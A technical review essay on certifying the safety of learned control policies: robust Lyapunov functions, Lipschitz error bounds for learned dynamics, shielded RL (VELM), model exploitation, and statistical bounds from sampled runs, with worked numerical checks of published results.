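A Lyapunov function V, which falls along every run, also shows that the system approaches a target. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) require V to fall despite any disturbance d up to a limit ε(x), which can depend on the state x. Of the directions in which the disturbance can push, the worst is the one in which V rises fastest. A push in that direction adds at most the steepness of V there, multiplied by ε(x), to V's rate of change. Including this term in the condition covers every disturbance within the limit, so the verifier doesn't have to search over d.

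A small example shows why it matters whether the error bound depends on the state. Let x change at a rate of −x + d, where d is the model error, and let V = x². Then V changes at a rate of −2x² + 2xd. If d can be anything up to 0.1 in size, V is certain to fall only when x is more than 0.1 from zero, so the system approaches zero but may never settle there. If d is at most 0.1 times the size of x, V falls everywhere except at zero, and the system settles at zero. The second bound suits a model that is exact at the target and less accurate farther away. Wei and colleagues allow for the first case by excluding a small ball around the target, inside which V may rise.

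They train V and the controller together, as networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change. This limit gives tight bounds on the curvature of V, which their branch-and-bound verifier uses to rule out large boxes of states at once. They tested the method on six simulated systems. The table gives the share of the state region that they certified with a two-layer V and the time taken to check that V falls.

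| System (state variables) | Assumed disturbance | Share certified | Their verifier | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | Torque up to 0.1 N·m, plus friction | 71.9% | 0.7 s | 2 of 4 runs finished in an hour |
| Unicycle on a circular path (2) | Turning rate off by up to 0.1 per second | 62.1% | 1.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Third-order system (3) | Up to 0.1 | 39.8% | 1.3 s | 1 of 4 runs finished in an hour |
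| Cart-pole (4) | Friction coefficient of 0.001 | 5.4% | 13 s | Unfinished after 4 hours |
| Flat quadrotor (6) | Wind acceleration up to 0.003 m/s² | Not given | 8.4 min | Unfinished after 6 hours |
| Robot arm (8) | Vertical force up to 0.025 N | Not given | 9.5 hours | Unfinished after 12 hours |

The certified regions are much larger than those for a classical linear controller, which covered 23.3 percent for the pendulum and 0.19 percent for the cart-pole. The 5.4 percent for the cart-pole is also better than it looks, because in four dimensions a box half as wide in every direction has only 6.25 percent of the volume.

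But the disturbances in the larger systems are tiny. Friction on the cart causes an acceleration of about 0.01 m/s², roughly a thousandth of gravity, and the assumed wind is weaker. The verifier can also report success once it has computed the worst value of the condition to within one millionth. For the quadrotor and the arm, V only has to fall at a rate of a millionth of the distance from the target, so in parts of their regions this result would not strictly prove that V falls.

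Wei and colleagues write that the guarantee is "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself". If the bound is certain, so is the guarantee, and if the bound holds with 99 percent confidence, so does the guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) notes, however, that the model error is typically unknown and varies with the system's operating range, and that estimates of it from data are often heuristic.

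### What a larger error bound costs

Assuming a very large error makes the proof harder or impossible. With the three-leaf policy, the range from −1 to 1 is invariant for any error up to 0.5, but at 0.51 neither that range nor any smaller one is invariant. The error can then push the vehicle outward by 0.01 more per step than the policy corrects, so a vehicle that starts at 0.4 can leave the range after eleven steps.

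In an unstable system, the invariant region shrinks gradually as the limit on the error grows. Suppose an offset x grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and the actuator can push by at most 0.1. Then x' = 1.2x + u + d, where u is the push and d is the error, which is at most e in size. The policy cancels the offset if it can, and otherwise pushes back with full force. The largest invariant range runs from −c to c, where c = 0.5 − 5e. At either end of this range, a full push just balances the growth plus the largest error.

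| Error limit e | Largest invariant range |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 to 0.50 |
| 0.02 | −0.40 to 0.40 |
| 0.05 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| 0.08 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| 0.09 | None |

Allowing for an error of 0.05, half of what the actuator can correct, halves the certified range. The proof then doesn't cover an agent that has to start from 0.3, even though the true error may be far smaller than 0.05.

The pendulum results of Junnarkar and colleagues suggest a similar loss. The certified area for their initial controller was 8.2 when the disturbance was an outside torque of up to a tenth of the actuator's limit, and 6.0 when the actuator's strength could be off by up to a quarter. They attribute the difference to having to cover every actuator in the range. The comparison is rough because the two experiments also certify different properties.

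Overestimating the error also restricts the policy at run time if a safety filter uses the certified set to override unsafe actions. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a filter whose robustness margin shrinks the safe set and makes the filter more restrictive. In the unstable system above, a filter built for e = 0.05 would treat an offset of 0.3 as outside its safe set, even though the policy could hold the system there indefinitely if the true error were 0.02.

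## What do training trajectories establish about states never visited?

Relying on a proof with an error limit of 0.05 requires a reason to believe that the real error never exceeds 0.05. The obvious source of evidence is the training log, which may hold millions of transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state.

### Checking a log against the model

Suppose the lane model allows an error of 0.1, so the next state must be within 0.1 of x + u. At x = 0.9 the three-leaf policy outputs −0.5, and the model allows next states from 0.3 to 0.5. The model therefore covers a logged step from 0.9 to 0.45 but not one from 0.9 to 0.7. One uncovered step shows that the model is not an over-approximation. Checking each transition takes a subtraction and a comparison and needs no solver.

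If a logged run starts in a permitted state and all its transitions are covered, the single-run guarantee implies that the run was safe. But we can establish this without a model or a proof by checking that every state in the log lies between −1 and 1. The coverage check is useful for testing the model, because it can expose errors even when every logged state is safe. For example, the step from 0.9 to 0.7 is safe but shows that the model is wrong.

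Control engineers call this kind of agreement conformance. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) orders three versions from weakest to strongest: reachset, trace and simulation conformance. Reachset conformance requires only that, at each time step, the states the model can reach include every state the real system reaches. If runs can start anywhere from −1 to 1, the lane model can reach any state from −0.6 to 0.6 after one step. A real step from 0.9 to 0.6 is compatible with that, although the model has no such transition. This weak version is enough for safety, because if the model's reachable sets contain no bad states, the real system can't reach one either. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), it is also necessary, but a finite number of samples can confirm it only for those samples.

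Many methods also set the error limit to the largest error in the log. Every transition in the log then falls within the limit by construction, so the limit can only be tested on transitions that weren't used to set it.

Earlier versions of the policy produced the training log. Its transitions are still valid evidence about the environment, because the next state depends on the current state and the action, not on which policy chose the action. But the final policy may reach states that are not in the log, or take an action that no earlier version tried in a familiar state.

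Suppose a million logged transitions all start between −0.6 and 0.6, and each ends within 0.02 of x + u. Beyond 0.9, the road slopes and pushes the vehicle outward by an extra 0.7 per step. At 0.95 the policy outputs −0.5, and the vehicle moves to 1.15, out of its lane. The solver's proof is still correct for x + u with errors up to 0.1, and every logged transition is within that bound. Another million transitions from the same range wouldn't reveal the slope.

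### From samples to nearby states

A function can match every entry in a finite log and take any values elsewhere, so the data constrain what happens in unvisited states only with an added assumption about the environment. The most common assumption is smoothness, expressed as a Lipschitz constant for the true dynamics, which limits how much the outcome can change between nearby state-action pairs.

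*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) bases a proof on this assumption. The system moves continuously, and an unknown function f gives its rate of change for each state and action. One neural network, φ, learns f from samples. A second provides a controller and a Lyapunov function V.

To bound the error of φ at an arbitrary state-action pair p, let q be the nearest sample. The error at p is at most the change in f between p and q, plus the error of φ at q, plus the change in φ between q and p:

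```
|f(p) - φ(p)|  <=  |f(p) - f(q)| + |f(q) - φ(q)| + |φ(q) - φ(p)|
               <=     K_f r      +       α       +     K_φ r
```

Here r is the largest distance from any pair in the region to its nearest sample, α is the largest fitting error at any sample, and K_f and K_φ are the Lipschitz constants of f and φ. The bound adds the two constants because f and φ might change in opposite directions. If a Lipschitz constant for the error f − φ is known, it can replace the sum.

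In the lane example, suppose the error changes by at most 1 per unit of x while the action stays the same, and the samples between −0.6 and 0.6 are so dense that the gaps there don't matter. The state x = 1 is 0.4 from the nearest sample with the same action, so the error there is at most 0.02 + 0.4 = 0.42. This is below the policy's error margin of 0.5, so the proof holds for the whole range from −1 to 1, although the log has no data beyond 0.6. The limit of 1 per unit rules out the sloping road, where the error would have to rise by more than 2 per unit between 0.6 and 0.9. With a limit of 2 per unit, the bound at x = 1 would be 0.82, and the log would not support the proof.

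Zhou and colleagues put the bound into the solver's query. Let M be the greatest steepness of V. Replacing φ with f changes the rate at which V falls by at most M times the error bound. They therefore pick a number β larger than that product and require V to fall along φ at a rate of more than β. dReal searches for a state that breaks this stronger condition:

```
x is outside a small ball around the target
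and  ( V(x) <= 0   or   rate of change of V along φ  >=  -β )
```

If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", V also decreases along the unknown f everywhere outside the ball. Wei and colleagues used a similar disturbance term but assumed its size, which here comes from the samples and the Lipschitz constants.

Two of the experiments are a unicycle following a circular path and a pendulum balanced upright. Their published constants can be checked by hand:

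| | Unicycle | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| K_f, true dynamics | 45 | 33.2 |
| K_φ, learned network | 108 | 633.8 |
| r, distance to nearest sample | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| α, largest fitting error | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Error bound | 0.0223 | 0.0384 |
| M, steepness of V | 4.43 | 0.51 |
| M times the error bound | 0.0988 | 0.0196 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.02 |

For the unicycle, (45 + 108) × 0.0001 + 0.007 = 0.0223, and multiplying by 4.43 gives about 0.099, just within the limit of 0.1. The pendulum is just as close to its limit. Most of its error bound comes from the learned network, whose constant is 19 times that of the pendulum itself. A network can fit a smooth function well at the samples and still be steep between them. One remedy is to use a network with a built-in limit on its steepness. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) derives a similar worst-case bound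 for such networks.

### The number of samples

On a square grid of samples, the point farthest from any sample is the center of a cell, about 0.71 grid spacings away. For every point in a square with sides of length 1 to be within 0.0001 of a sample, the grid must therefore have about 50 million samples. The same coverage takes 650 billion samples for a cube with sides of the same length, and 10 million billion for the four-dimensional equivalent, which has as many dimensions as a cart-pole has state variables.

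For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables and no control input, Zhou and colleagues used 9 million samples from a square with sides of length 3. If the samples formed a regular grid, every point in the square would be within about 0.0007 of a sample, but random samples leave larger gaps.

The unicycle's network has three inputs, namely two state variables and a turning command between −5 and 5. A grid over all three with the published distance would need about 13 trillion points. It is hard to see how the experiment could have had samples that close together in every input. If they were that close only in the two state variables, the guarantee would also need some knowledge of how the command affects the motion. (In the true equations, it is simply added to the turning rate.)

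These samples are also spread evenly over the region, unlike those in a training log. An agent's transitions cluster along the paths it takes, so r is tiny near those paths and large everywhere else. An even spread requires putting the system in every kind of state and trying every kind of action there, including the dangerous ones. In a simulator this only takes time, but on a road it creates the dangers that verification is meant to prevent.

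### What the samples cannot supply

Zhou and colleagues explicitly assume that the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics is known. In their experiments it comes from the true equations, which the method otherwise treats as unknown. For the pendulum, the equation's sensitivities to angle, speed and command are 19.62, 2.67 and 26.67, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 33.2, the constant in the table. If a system's equations are unknown, the constant has to come from another source, such as a limit on the forces involved.

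It can't come from the log alone. The natural estimate is the steepest slope between any two samples. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) adjusts this slope for noise, where s is the input, y the outcome, and e_s and e_y the largest measurement errors in each:

```
( |y_j - y_k| - 2 e_y )  /  ( |s_j - s_k| + 2 e_s )
```

The estimate is the largest value of this ratio over all pairs of samples. No pair can give a value above the true constant, so the estimate is a lower bound, but the proof needs an upper bound. With enough data, the estimate is close to the true constant with high probability. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) notes that such estimates converge only in the limit and that a finite data set gives a confidence bound. These results depend on sampling the whole region.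 The lane log has no samples beyond 0.6, so it contains no information about the sloping road, however long it gets.

A single Lipschitz constant for the whole region has to be large enough for its steepest part. *On the Stability of Datatic Control Systems* (2024) finds that, even if the constant is correct, the resulting uncertainty is often too large for the stability check to succeed. The paper instead estimates a local constant around each data point. The check then succeeds more often, but its result depends on many estimates instead of one.

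The method has other requirements too:

- **Exact measurements.** Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real measurements are noisy, while theirs came from solving the equations. The bound for Lipschitz networks adds the largest measurement error as a separate term. An error of 0.01 would raise the unicycle's bound from 0.0223 to 0.0323, and multiplying by 4.43 gives 0.143, well above the β of 0.1.
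- **No jumps.** In toy Pong, the ball reverses direction when it hits a wall. Two almost identical states, one just before the bounce and one just short of it, can have very different next velocities, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists.
- **Knowledge near the target.** V has to level off at the target, so it can't keep falling at a rate of more than β there. Zhou and colleagues leave out a small ball around the target and assume that the linear approximation of the dynamics at that point is known. They also assume that a classical linear controller would stabilize the system from anywhere in the ball.

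Zhou and colleagues tested their Lyapunov functions on the true equations and found all three valid. This supports the method on these examples, but nobody could run this check on an environment whose equations are really unknown.

### Known terms with unknown coefficients

Training trajectories establish much more about unvisited states under a stronger assumption. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the next state is a weighted sum of terms from a known list, and that only the weights are unknown. Suppose the lane dynamics have the form x' = ax + bu. One logged step goes from 0.3 to 0.3 with u = 0, which gives a = 1. Another goes from 0.8 to 0.35 with u = −0.5, which then gives b = 0.9, so these two transitions determine the dynamics for every state and action.

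Their method does this with a single run, provided the run is varied enough to determine all the weights. For a polynomial system with five possible terms, a run of length six was enough. Z3 could then use the exact formula to check candidate barrier certificates, and it rejected candidates until one passed in the seventh round. For a system with exponentials and squared sines and cosines, a run of length seven was enough, and dReal accepted the second candidate.

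The method here used seven samples and the one for the Van der Pol oscillator used 9 million, though both systems have two state variables, because the methods make different assumptions. Wooding and colleagues' method needs noise-free data and a list that includes every term in the true dynamics. If part of the road slopes and the list has no slope term, the two transitions above still give a = 1 and b = 0.9, with no sign that anything is missing. Extra transitions reveal the omission only if some come from the sloping part. Wooding and colleagues mention related methods that allow for missing terms, but those need a known bound on the terms' size.

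### VELM: learning the equations during training

VELM, a training method from 2024, doesn't need the list in advance. Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, describe a loop that alternates between the real environment and a learned model of it:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and log the transitions. The initial policy is random and has no protection.
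2. Use symbolic regression, which searches over combinations of arithmetic, sines and cosines, to find a formula that predicts the next state. Add an error band as wide as the largest error in the log.
3. Improve the neural policy by training it inside this model.
4. Fit a simpler controller to the neural policy, with a separate linear rule for each time step, and adjust it until Flow* proves it safe in the model for the full length of the task.
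5. Return to step 1 with a shield, which replaces the neural policy's action with the simpler controller's whenever the action could lead outside the verified region.

VELM uses the coverage check to decide when to replace the model, repeating step 2 only if a new transition falls outside the error band. This is a real test of the model because VELM did not use the new transitions to set the band.

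For cart-pole, the regression produced rules that resemble the known physics. The learned rules for position and angle add 0.02 times the corresponding velocity, which matches the simulator's time step of 0.02 seconds. The rule for the pole's angular velocity includes the term 0.3cos(θ − 1.58), where θ is the pole's angle. This is nearly the same as 0.3sin θ, the effect of gravity, because shifting a cosine by about 1.571 turns it into a sine. When the pole is upright and still, with no push, the printed formula changes the angular velocity by about −0.003 per step. The modeled pole therefore begins to fall while the real pole would stay up, and the error band must be wide enough to cover such differences.

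Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten simulated environments: a pendulum, adaptive cruise control, two tasks in which a robot must avoid an obstacle, a car with a speed limit, a car that circles an obstacle, three versions of cart-pole, and a molecular network with seven state variables. They ran each with five random seeds and counted unsafe steps in the true environment throughout training. They report "nearly zero" violations after the initial policy. In total, VELM had 99.7 percent fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier method that learns a neural network model and looks only a few steps ahead.

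Violations were "nearly zero" rather than zero, even though Flow* had proved every controller safe in the model. Wang and Zhu prove that the shielded policy stays safe as long as the band covers every real transition. If the software is correct, each remaining violation must have followed a transition that the band did not cover. They also give a probabilistic version: if the band misses each transition with probability below 0.001, a run has at least an 82 percent chance of being safe after 200 steps.

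The share of actions the shield changed ranged from 1 percent in a cart-pole task with a swinging pole to 49 percent in the molecular network. Rewards were similar to those of an unprotected agent except in the molecular network. A later paper, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also suggests that a learned model can be good enough for shielding. In most environments, shields based on a learned model led to about as many violations as shields based on the true model.

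VELM's main advantage over a fixed log is that it keeps collecting data with the current policy. The shield keeps that policy inside the verified region, so the agent spends its time in states where new transitions test the model. However, the initial policy runs without the shield, which makes the method easier to justify in a simulator than on a real machine.

### Why optimization seeks out model errors

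Step 3 of that loop trains the policy inside the learned model, which introduces model exploitation. Training selects policies for high predicted reward, so it favors policies whose reward the model overestimates. *RENEW* (2026) describes the result as artificially high returns that don't transfer to the true environment. A model can therefore be accurate on nearly all of its training data and still be wrong about the states that the policy trained in it will visit.

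Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, constructs a case in which almost perfect data don't help. An agent makes a series of choices between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of 0 or 1 at the end. Every sequence earns 0.5 on average except the all-0 sequence, which earns 0.25. The learned model is correct about all the other sequences but predicts 0.75 for this one. With 20 choices, random exploration tries the all-0 sequence about once in a million runs, so a log of 100,000 runs has about a 91 percent chance of not including it. The planner always picks this sequence because it has the highest predicted reward.

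The same pressure acts on safety when an engineer keeps training policies until one passes verification. If the model leaves out dangerous transitions in part of the state space, policies that go there pass more easily, so the search favors them. The solver protects against errors within the band, so the search can benefit only where the true error is larger than the band, which is most likely where there is little data. In one of VELM's cart-pole tasks, the reward is the square of the cart's distance from the center, and the cart must stay within 0.9 of the center. The best policy takes the cart close to that limit, where a cautious earlier policy would have logged few transitions.

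*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if some policy A earns more than some policy B in the model but less in the true environment. The paper proves that if a model shows no difference between two policies that differ in the true environment, it must also reverse the order of some pair, provided the agent can choose from all policies that pick actions at random with adjustable probabilities. The only exceptions are models or environments in which every policy earns the same. The result still holds if the choice is limited to nearly optimal policies. The proof does not show that training will find a reversed pair, and many reversals may be too small to matter.

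The paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before large reversals become possible. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, and the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most 0.01. A reversal in which each side prefers its own choice by more than 1 is then impossible for planning horizons of up to 11 steps. If the probabilities are off by at most 0.0001, the limit is 101 steps, so making the model 100 times as accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold. These results assume a finite number of states and are of little use for deterministic motion, where even a tiny error in the predicted position counts as the maximum difference of 1.

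Exploitation isn't always severe in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans inside a learned model, and its predicted rewards were close to the actual rewards in thirty test runs of a task that requires swinging a two-part pendulum upright. The paper says this is likely because the method predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step. This is evidence from one task, and a short planning horizon is little help to a safety proof that has to cover a whole run.

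Suwandi also gives a bound on the damage, which depends on how the final policy's runs differ from those in the log. Let η be the model's average excess prediction error per run under the policy that produced the log, measured in bits. Call a situation poorly covered if the final policy reaches it more than c times as often as the logging policy did, and let q be the probability that a run of the final policy enters one. For a single true environment, the probability of any event, such as a crash, then differs between the model and reality by at most

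```
q + square root of (0.35 c η)
```

With η = 0.0001, c = 10 and q = 0.02, the bound is about 0.039, so if the crash risk under the model is 1 percent, the true risk is at most 4.9 percent. Suwandi shows that neither term can be dropped. In the example with 20 choices, η is less than a millionth of a bit, but the final policy takes the misjudged sequence a million times as often as random exploration did, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

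The mismatch disappears if the final policy produces the log. With c = 1 and q = 0, the same η of 0.0001 gives a bound of about 0.006. But η is an average over all the runs the policy could produce, and a log contains only some of them.

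## What can sampled runs say about runs that have not happened?

Logged runs can support statistical claims about future runs if they are independent samples from the conditions that the policy will meet in use. This method needs no equations or Lipschitz constant, but it can only put a bound on how often the policy fails and can't show that it never fails.

### Counting clean runs

Suppose a fixed policy fails in a fraction p of all runs. A run here means a whole episode, with a freshly drawn starting state and fresh random disturbances. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, the chance of 688 clean runs is 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or just under 0.001, and if p is larger, the chance is smaller still. After 688 clean runs, we can therefore put the failure rate below 1 percent with 99.9 percent confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to a chosen small probability δ gives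 the general bound:

```
p  <=  1 - δ^(1/n)      with confidence 1 - δ
```

| Clean runs | Upper bound on p, 95% confidence | Upper bound on p, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 688 | 0.43% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.07% |

The 99.9 percent confidence means that if the true failure rate were 1 percent or more, fewer than one in a thousand such tests would show no failures. It is not the probability that this policy's failure rate is below 1 percent, which also depends on how common such policies are.

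The toy Pong decision tree played fifty perfect test games before Z3 found a starting state from which it loses. At 95 percent confidence, fifty perfect games are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5.8 percent. Showing at the same confidence that a policy fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure. The steps within a run aren't independent samples, so 688 runs of 200 steps count as 688 samples, and they provide no evidence about what happens after step 200.

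A test with some failures still gives an upper bound on the failure probability p. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for k failures: the bound is the largest p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is still δ. At 99.9 percent confidence (δ = 0.001), one failure in 688 runs raises the bound from 1.0 to about 1.3 percent. Discarding the failure and restarting the count would make the stated confidence wrong.

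### Why training runs do not count

The formula doesn't apply to the clean runs in a training log, even if there are thousands of them. Most come from earlier versions of the policy, which may have failed more or less often than the final one. Training also selected the final policy because it did well on this data.

Choosing a policy by its results on the sampled runs can alone make the bound invalid. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate policies, each of which fails in 10 percent of runs, and tests each on 50 runs. Each candidate has a 0.5 percent chance of finishing all 50 without a failure, so on average about five will do so. If the developer keeps one of these and applies the formula, it gives a bound of 5.8 percent for a policy that fails 10 percent of the time.

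The simplest remedy is to freeze the policy and then collect fresh runs. If the policy fails the test and the developer retrains it, the new version needs another fresh set. Collecting one in a simulator takes only computing time. With recorded data, the developer has to hold some back for testing, and that data can't be used to improve the policy.

The alternative is a bound that holds for all candidates at once. For m candidates, the chance that some bad one gets a clean record is at most m times the chance for a single one, so replacing δ with δ/m is enough. With 1,000 candidates, a 1 percent bound at 99.9 percent confidence then takes 1,375 clean runs instead of 688. The number is far larger if every possible setting of a neural network's parameters counts as a candidate. The smaller Pensieve policy that Zangooei and colleagues verified has 27,142 parameters, and at 32 bits each, the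 same calculation requires about 60 million clean runs. Paccagnan and colleagues note that bounds covering a whole class of designs are often too loose to be useful.

These bounds also require samples that don't depend on the policy, such as a starting state and a sequence of wind gusts, which a simulator can replay for any candidate policy. Runs in an ordinary training log don't meet this requirement because they depend on the actions the policy chose at the time.

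Two other methods give guarantees that depend on how training went. PAC-Bayes bounds start from a probability distribution over policies, chosen before seeing the data, and weaken the further the trained distribution is from it. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning a small error with high confidence.) In their basic form, they cover a policy drawn at random from the trained distribution, not one particular policy. Pick-to-Learn, from Paccagnan and colleagues, trains on a few samples, finds the remaining sample on which the resulting policy does worst, adds it to the training set and repeats. If training needs only 10 of 1,000 samples, the other 990 in effect serve as a test. The guarantee is stronger when training needs fewer samples.

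### Certifying the model instead of the policy

Sampling can also test the abstract model. Suppose we freeze the lane policy, record the largest model error in each of 688 fresh runs, and use the largest of these values, say 0.05, as the error limit. With 99.9 percent confidence, at most 1 percent of new runs will contain a larger error. To see why, let t be the error that 1 percent of runs exceed. The limit is too low only if all 688 runs stayed below t, which has probability 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or about 0.001. The bound holds even though we chose the limit from the same runs, because we used them to set only one number.

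If the solver then proves that every run with errors up to 0.05 is safe, we can be 99.9 percent confident that at least 99 percent of runs are safe. The uncertainty is in whether the model covers that many runs, since the solver has proved that all the runs the model covers are safe.

For one policy and one property, 688 clean test runs would have given the same 1 percent bound without a solver. The model is more useful when there are many properties, because every property the solver proves is true of every covered run. This includes properties that someone thinks of after seeing the data, which would need fresh runs to test directly.

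Most models have more than one adjustable number. The scenario approach, a theory of optimization from random samples, covers this case. If a suitable optimization fits d numbers to n runs, the probability that the model covers less than a fraction 1 − ε of new runs is at most

```
sum over i from 0 to d-1 of   C(n,i) ε^i (1-ε)^(n-i)
```

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n runs. For d = 1, this is (1 − ε)ⁿ, the zero-failure bound again.

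*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* applies this to error bands around a given model. For a pendulum with d = 5, 500 recorded runs guarantee 95 percent coverage with confidence above 99.9999 percent, and 98 percent coverage takes about 1,160 runs. In 2,400 repetitions with simulated data, coverage fell below the 99-percent-confidence bound 5 times, and up to 24 would have been acceptable. The method also worked on recordings from an industrial robot arm, but each "run" there was a half-second window.

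The guarantee applies only to the kind of conformance used to fit the model. The pendulum model fitted for reachset conformance, the weakest kind, covered 99 percent of new runs in that sense but could not reproduce any of them step by step. For a simulated quadrotor, the strongest kind required sets about 1.7 times as wide in each dimension.

Other methods build a finite abstraction directly from samples. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes work that samples short trajectories of an unknown system and gives PAC guarantees that the abstraction includes the system's behavior, even over unlimited time. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) learns an interval Markov decision process from noisy samples, but also needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions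 of Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses a probabilistic version of the simulation condition to ensure that the success probability computed in the abstraction is a lower bound on the real one.

### Learned models with a guarantee on their quality

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, AAMAS 2025) applies PAC bounds to agents whose observations are too complex for a hand-written model. The agents cross a series of rooms while avoiding moving opponents, in a grid world and in the video game Doom. A network maps each observation to one of finitely many "latent" states, and training produces a small Markov decision process over these states and a policy that acts on them.

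They measure the model's quality by its transition loss L. At each step, the environment and the model each give a probability distribution over the next latent state. L is the average total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. Suppose success t steps from now counts as γᵗ, for a discount factor γ below 1. The expected score in the environment and in the model then differs, on average over the states the policy visits, by at most

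```
γ L / (1 - γ)
```

L is unknown, but it is at most one minus the average probability that the model assigned to the next state that occurred. By their theorem, about 15,000 suitably sampled transitions are enough to estimate this upper bound to within 0.01 at 95 percent confidence.

The measured bounds on L were between 0.32 and 0.48 for Doom and between 0.48 and 0.78 for the grid world. With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies L by 99, so even the lowest bound allows two scores to differ by about 32. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee rules nothing out unless L is below about 0.01. Part of the problem may be that the estimate counts randomness as error. A perfect model of a coin toss gives each outcome probability 0.5, so its estimated loss is 0.5 although its true loss is 0.

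Their simulations provide better evidence. In Doom with 8 opponents at the start, the model predicted a score of 0.242 and the simulated average was 0.234. With 20 opponents, the model predicted 0.087 and the simulated average was 0.069. The grid-world model was much less accurate. In one setting, it predicted 0.434 and the simulated average was 0.010.

### Simulation-gap functions

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, measure how far a simple mathematical model is from a detailed simulator with random sensor and motor errors. Let f(x, u) be the model's next state after action u in state x, and F(x, u, w) the simulator's, where w is the random part. A simulation-gap function γ (not the discount factor above) bounds the difference for each state variable i:

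```
| average over w of F_i(x,u,w)  -  f_i(x,u) |   <=   γ_i(x,u)
```

Like the disturbance limit that Wei and colleagues used, γ can vary with the state, and it can also vary with the action.

To find γ, they choose sample states so that every state is within a small distance of one, try every action in each, and repeat each trial 1,000 times to estimate the average. They then use optimization to fit a simple formula that lies above all the measured gaps. They add one allowance for states between the samples, using Lipschitz constants as in the previous section, and another for errors in the averages. The second allowance comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which, if the variance is known, limits how often an average is far from its true value.

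For a TurtleBot with 441 actions in the Gazebo simulator, the published spacing would require at least 4.9 million sample states and more than two trillion simulated steps. Data collection took 8.7 hours, so the experiment probably used far fewer states, perhaps because the robot moves the same way wherever it stands.

A controller from their earlier method, which ignored the simulator's randomness, hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, so by the zero-failure bound its collision rate in Gazebo from that one starting state is below 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence.

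Their formal guarantee of 95.95 percent is the confidence that the gap bound is right, not the share of runs that succeed, and it concerns the average trajectory. The average can be safe even when every run is unsafe. If half the runs leave the lane at −1.2 and half at 1.2, the average is 0. The published numbers also don't support the figure, since putting their variance bounds, tolerances and 1,000 repetitions into their own formula gives about 57 percent. The calculation also treats one state and action at a time, but the bound must hold at every step of a run.

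The gap bound allows a position error of about 0.11 per step, while the robot can move at most 0.01 per step. No controller could avoid obstacles if errors that large always pushed the robot in the worst direction. Sangeerth and colleagues don't give details of how the controller uses the bound, so the 1,000 clean runs are the stronger evidence.

In the second experiment, a controller had to keep a pendulum in the PyBullet simulator within a range of angles and speeds. The earlier method's controller violated the limits, but the average of 1,000 runs with the new controller stayed within them. The stated guarantee for the new controller is 93.8 percent.

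The target in both experiments is a high-fidelity simulator, not a physical machine. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work.

### From simulation to real cart-poles and quadrotors

Two other studies from 2026 did move their policies to physical machines. Both build on SMC-ES (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), which trains a network with an evolution strategy that tries random changes to the weights and moves toward those that work better. Once a policy succeeds in all its training scenarios, SMC-ES tests it in freshly sampled ones. Any scenario in which it fails joins the training set, and training resumes. If a test ends without a failure, the policy's failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ.

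In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) set both ε and δ to 1 percent, so 459 clean runs are enough. They began with a region of starting states in which a linear controller is provably safe for a linear model. Each time a policy passed the test, they enlarged the region and continued training.

Repeated testing weakens the stated confidence, because each bad policy has up to a 1 percent chance of passing. Over 20 independent tests of bad policies, the chance that at least one passes can reach 18 percent. Dividing δ by 20 would keep that chance below 1 percent and raise the number of clean runs required per test only from 459 to 757.

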